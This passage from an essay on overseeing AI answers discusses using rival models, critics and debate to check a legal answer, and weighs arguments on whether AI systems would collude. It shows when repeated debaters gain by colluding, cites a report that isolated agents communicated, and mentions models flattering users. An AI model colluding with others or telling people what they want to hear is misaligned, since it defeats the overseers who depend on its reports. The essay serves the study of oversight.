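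An aid can also deserve more trust than the answerer for its honesty and less for its competence. localdeity observed that an overseer may be well intentioned but less competent than the system it watches. For example, an owner might reasonably trust an older model with a long public record not to deceive them, yet doubt that it would notice a subtle omission. The objection doesn't distinguish honesty from competence, and an honest but limited aid can still be useful if the owner knows its limits.

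### Many overseers instead of one

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, objected that serious versions of the plan start with an ordinary Tokyo policeman, whom people can understand, rather than a monster. This policeman helps create a slightly more powerful one who still does what people want, and so on. If one of them reports that the next would be a Godzilla, the process can stop.

Wentworth answered that a chain of a hundred creatures, each trying to control the next, only makes it more certain that something will go wrong. Kulveit replied that there could be many interlinked chains, so one broken link would not matter much, just as Tokyo still functions even though it surely has some corrupt police officers.

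The arithmetic supports Kulveit if the chains fail independently. If one chain of ten checks works about 60% of the time, as in the earlier example, at least one of three independent chains works about 94% of the time. If all three consist of copies of the same models and fail together, the figure stays at 60%. People must also act when only one chain raises an alarm, which means responding to more false alarms.

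### Rivals who compete for approval

The conclusion may be wrong even if the owner can trust none of the systems, because a weaker party can benefit from competition among rivals it does not trust. In the comments on *Godzilla Strategies*, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that weaker parties routinely do better when several better-informed parties compete for their approval. Customers gain when companies compete to prove that their products are better. Small states get better treatment when several superpowers want their allegiance, and politicians who face election rivals treat people better than those who do not.

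Shulman also argued that setting AIs against each other does not add a monster, because the alternative to having monsters A and B is having two copies of A, or one A of twice the size. With different monsters, people can at least support the more helpful one.

Wentworth replied that this works only while human support matters to the competitors. In the films, human efforts to fight Godzilla mostly fail, and Wentworth expects that once AI systems reach human level and can copy themselves easily, they will gain such an advantage that human preferences will hardly matter. That is a serious objection to relying on competition between superintelligent systems, but AI companies today do want the shop owner's business.

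A more immediate difficulty for the owner is that approval can reward agreement rather than accuracy. Critics of elections have long worried that candidates tell voters what the voters already believe, because a policy whose merits are not obvious is hard to campaign on. Similarly, two models competing for the owner's approval today might both say that the repair clause is unenforceable, as the owner hopes. They would have more reason to be accurate if the owner chose between them after a court had ruled. Debate avoids part of this problem by assigning one model to argue for the unwelcome answer.

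### Whether the systems would collude

Competition protects the owner only if the systems really compete. *Collusion* is cooperation between AI systems that defeats the purpose of setting them against each other. A critic would be colluding if it saw the error in the lease answer but kept quiet so that the answerer would do the same for it later. People disagree about what counts as collusion. One possible definition, raised in a discussion of *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, is a secret agreement. One objection is that secrecy is irrelevant if the people who set up the systems never expected them to have a way to communicate.

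Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, argues that sufficiently advanced systems would cooperate with each other despite people's efforts to prevent it. Suppose twenty systems, all much smarter than their designers, would each do better if they all cooperated than if they all betrayed one another. Each can predict how the others will probably reason, and can cooperate only if the others are likely to do the same. The designers may have tried to make betrayal the best move, but the systems may find a strategy their designers missed. People cannot join the arrangement because they cannot predict the systems' reasoning well enough.

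Yudkowsky allows that a system might betray another whose goals are exactly opposed to its own, but thinks current training gives people far too little control over a model's goals to arrange this. Debate is meant to create this opposition through rewards instead. Suppose the winner of a debate gains 1 point, the loser loses 1, and each model also gains v, from something outside the game, whenever the judge accepts a false answer. In a single debate, the model arguing for the true answer gets 1 if it exposes the falsehood and v − 1 if it lets the other side win, so it will collude only if v is greater than 2.

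Over many debates, the two models can take turns losing. Each argues for the true side half the time, so its points average zero whether the true side always wins or always loses. Collusion is then worthwhile for any v above zero, provided each model can rely on the other to cooperate. Zero-sum rewards therefore protect the judge much less when the same two models debate repeatedly and can recognise each other.

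*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the best-known case that collusion is not inevitable, arguing that designers can choose conditions that make it difficult or effectively impossible. Repetition is one of its six conditions. The last column of the table applies all six to a shop owner who asks one public model about the lease and another for a critique.

| Condition | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | The shop owner's two models |
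|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Two |
| Effect of one defector | The scheme still works | The scheme fails | It fails if the critic objects and the owner can test the objection |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Much the same training text |
| Communication | Any system can reach any other | A few restricted channels | Whatever the owner copies from one chat to the other |
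| Repetition | Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions, mostly hidden | Usually one question, with no view of the other's record |
| Shared knowledge | All know these circumstances | They lack this knowledge | Neither can be sure which model the owner will consult |

Several features of the owner's situation make collusion difficult, although nobody designed it to do so. Its main weaknesses are that there are only two models and that they are similar.

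Adding critics helps most when a single refusal is enough to stop them from colluding. Suppose ten critics examine an answer, and each has a 20% chance of refusing to collude. If they decide independently, all ten collude only about 11% of the time. If they always reach the same decision, they collude 80% of the time. Whether critics would act independently is close to the center of the disagreement between Yudkowsky, who expects advanced systems to predict one another's reasoning and coordinate, and Drexler, who would give them different knowledge, goals and roles.

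Adding critics can also make collusion easier. Dictators keep their inner circles small because a plot doesn't need every member, and a larger circle offers more people to recruit. Six colluding critics out of ten can mislead an owner who accepts the majority view. But if the owner investigates any objection that they can test, one honest critic can defeat the other nine.

Drexler claims that some arrangement of AI systems can resist collusion, so one arrangement that fails does not refute the claim. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) proposes dividing up large tasks. Some AI systems compete to propose plans, others compete to find problems in them, and people choose among the plans. Trustworthy answers could then come from systems that nobody trusts individually. Yudkowsky grants that some group of possible superintelligent systems would not collude, but doubts that current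 training methods can produce such a group in time.

A basic debate does poorly by Drexler's standards because it has only two players, often copies of one model. Someone could therefore accept Drexler's argument for large, varied groups and still expect two superintelligent debaters to collude.

Drexler's conditions also have to hold in practice. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that AI agents meant to be isolated had communicated with one another. For the shop owner, though, two models are more likely to make the same mistake unintentionally than to collude.

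### A novice between two experts

People depended on experts they could not judge long before they had AI. The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Alvin Goldman later argued, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), that a novice who hears two experts disagree can sometimes have good reason to believe one of them. He discusses five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' assessments of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

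An argument helps a novice directly only if the novice can judge its premises. Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if the novice can't judge whether it is true and *exoteric* if the novice can. For the shop owner, claims about how courts treat commercial tenants are esoteric, while claims about the wording of section 2 are exoteric. Goldman also thinks a novice might learn something from how well each expert answers the other's objections. This indirect evidence is much weaker with AI systems, because a model can reply quickly and confidently to almost any objection, whether or not the reply is sound.

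Agreement among experts is weak evidence for a claim if they would agree whether or not it were true. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says. The number of followers adds nothing to the guru's word, because they would repeat a falsehood as readily as a truth. Correlated errors similarly weaken the evidence from agreement among AI models, even though the models are not followers in this sense.

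Third-party assessments include professional credentials. An AI model has no licence to practise law, but it does have test scores, and independent organisations evaluate leading models. These are weaker evidence than a licence. A high score on a general law exam does not show that the model can identify when a housing statute stops applying, and if the evaluator uses AI to grade the answers, relying on the score means trusting that AI too.

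Interests are easier to identify in people than in AI models. If the landlord pays an expert, the owner has an obvious reason to doubt the expert. A model's developer has known commercial interests, but the model's tendencies from training are harder to see, and rival models may share a bias toward answers that please the person asking. The owner can check for this bias by asking the same question in a new chat while posing as the landlord. If the new answer is that the clause is binding, at least one of the model's answers is wrong.

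Goldman considers track records perhaps the novice's best evidence. A claim that only experts can assess now may be one that novices can check later. Most people cannot calculate when a solar eclipse will occur, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. A person who has watched several such predictions come true has a reason to believe the next one without understanding the calculation.

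Track records are also the evidence that carries over best to AI, and a model can be tested on far more cases than a person. No lawyer would work through a thousand old lease disputes to prove their reliability to a shop owner, but a model can do it in an afternoon. The published decisions may have been in the model's training data, however, so recent or unpublished disputes make a fairer test. Developers also replace their models every few months, and one version's record is only indirect evidence about the next. For most novel legal questions, no later event shows whether an answer was right.

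### A chess player with two lying advisers

*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes a small test of whether a novice can use experts without knowing which are honest. Three stronger players advised a weak player, Alex, in a chess game against a computer. Zane honestly tried to help Alex win, while Aphyer and Adam secretly tried to make Alex lose. Alex knew that some of the advice was deceptive but not whose it was.

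On the US Chess Federation's rating scale, Alex's strength was very roughly 800 to 900, the advisers' was 1500 to 1600, and Zane estimated the computer's at 1200 to 1300. By the Elo formula, a player rated 850 would score about 9% of the points on average against an opponent rated 1250. Over about two and a half hours, the advisers discussed each move with Alex, and Alex won.

Afterwards, Alex gave a 70% chance that Aphyer, one of the liars, was the honest adviser. Adam had by then resigned and admitted to lying, which left only Aphyer and Zane to choose between. Alex had won by judging the moves instead of the advisers. Every move Alex played had the support of at least one adviser. Alex also took agreement among all three as a strong signal and avoided positions that looked risky. Alex found it much easier to judge whether a suggested move was good than to think of a good one.

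Alex benefited from advice while mistaken about who was giving it honestly, so using advice does not always require trusting the adviser. But chess suits this approach because the whole position is on the board, whereas the shop owner cannot see all the law that bears on the lease.

The twenty-first move shows that an adviser's honesty can reveal little about whether a particular piece of advice is good. Zane sincerely recommended moving the queen to an aggressive square. Aphyer also thought this was the best move, but invented a worry that the queen would be trapped there. Alex believed Aphyer and chose a more cautious move. When the players later analysed the game with a computer, they learned that the queen really could have been trapped, so Aphyer's lie had saved Alex from a mistake that might have lost the game.

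The liars also had less effect than they intended. They gave mostly good advice in the first half to earn Alex's trust, and the computer then played so badly that Aphyer never found a chance to do serious damage. Aphyer thought 15 more moves would quite likely have been enough. Adam was only 90% sure at the end that Zane was the honest one, so the liars apparently did not know each other's roles, which means the game did not test collusion.

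A second game went differently. The player, Max, was new to chess. The three advisers were rated roughly 1900 on Chess.com, and the computer was officially rated 1400. Max was short of time and sometimes confused about how to read the moves. At the decisive moment, one of the liars suggested taking a rook with a knight. The honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible blunder, but Max took the rook immediately and lost the queen on the next move. The computer won 12 moves later.

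Max lost but was better at identifying the liars than Alex, who won without knowing whom to trust. After the game, Max was sure that the adviser who had suggested the blunder was lying, and on learning that there had been a second liar, correctly named that person with 90% confidence. Max may have worked this out only after seeing the result, when it was too late to help.

The wider gap in skill also meant that the advisers could rarely explain to Max what would happen more than a move or two ahead, so they argued about general strategy instead. The honest adviser found it harder to justify good moves in those terms. An honest legal critic could have the same problem in a dispute over conflicting precedents.

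One game can show that a result is possible, but not how often it happens. A single win is compatible with any true success rate above about 5%, including the 9% expected of Alex without advisers. Zane organised only two games, and one win in two fits any rate from about 1% to 99%. The games also differed in the player's skill, the advisers and the opponent, so the difference in result cannot be attributed to the skill gap alone.

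### What the shop owner must still trust

The objection is weaker when an aid leads the owner to a text they can read than when it gives them only another opinion. Even with a statute, the owner must trust the publisher to provide an accurate and current copy. But the publisher has no part in the conversation and does not change the text to suit the answerer's argument.

| Aid | What the owner can test alone | What the owner must still trust |
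|---|---|---|
| The same model, asked again | Whether its answer changes | Nearly everything, including that the model is not repeating its own mistake |
| Another developer's model | Whether the two answers differ | That the models do not share an error about housing law or a tendency to please the owner |
| A critique that says section 2 covers only dwellings | The wording of section 2 | That the critic has not left out another section or a court decision that matters more |
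| A debate between two models | Any section the debaters cite on the disputed point | That the debaters are true opponents of similar skill, and that one of them raised the decisive point |
| The quoted statute, read in its official version | The accuracy of the quotation and the definition of "tenant" | That the published text is current, that no other law or decision changes its effect, and that the owner has understood it |
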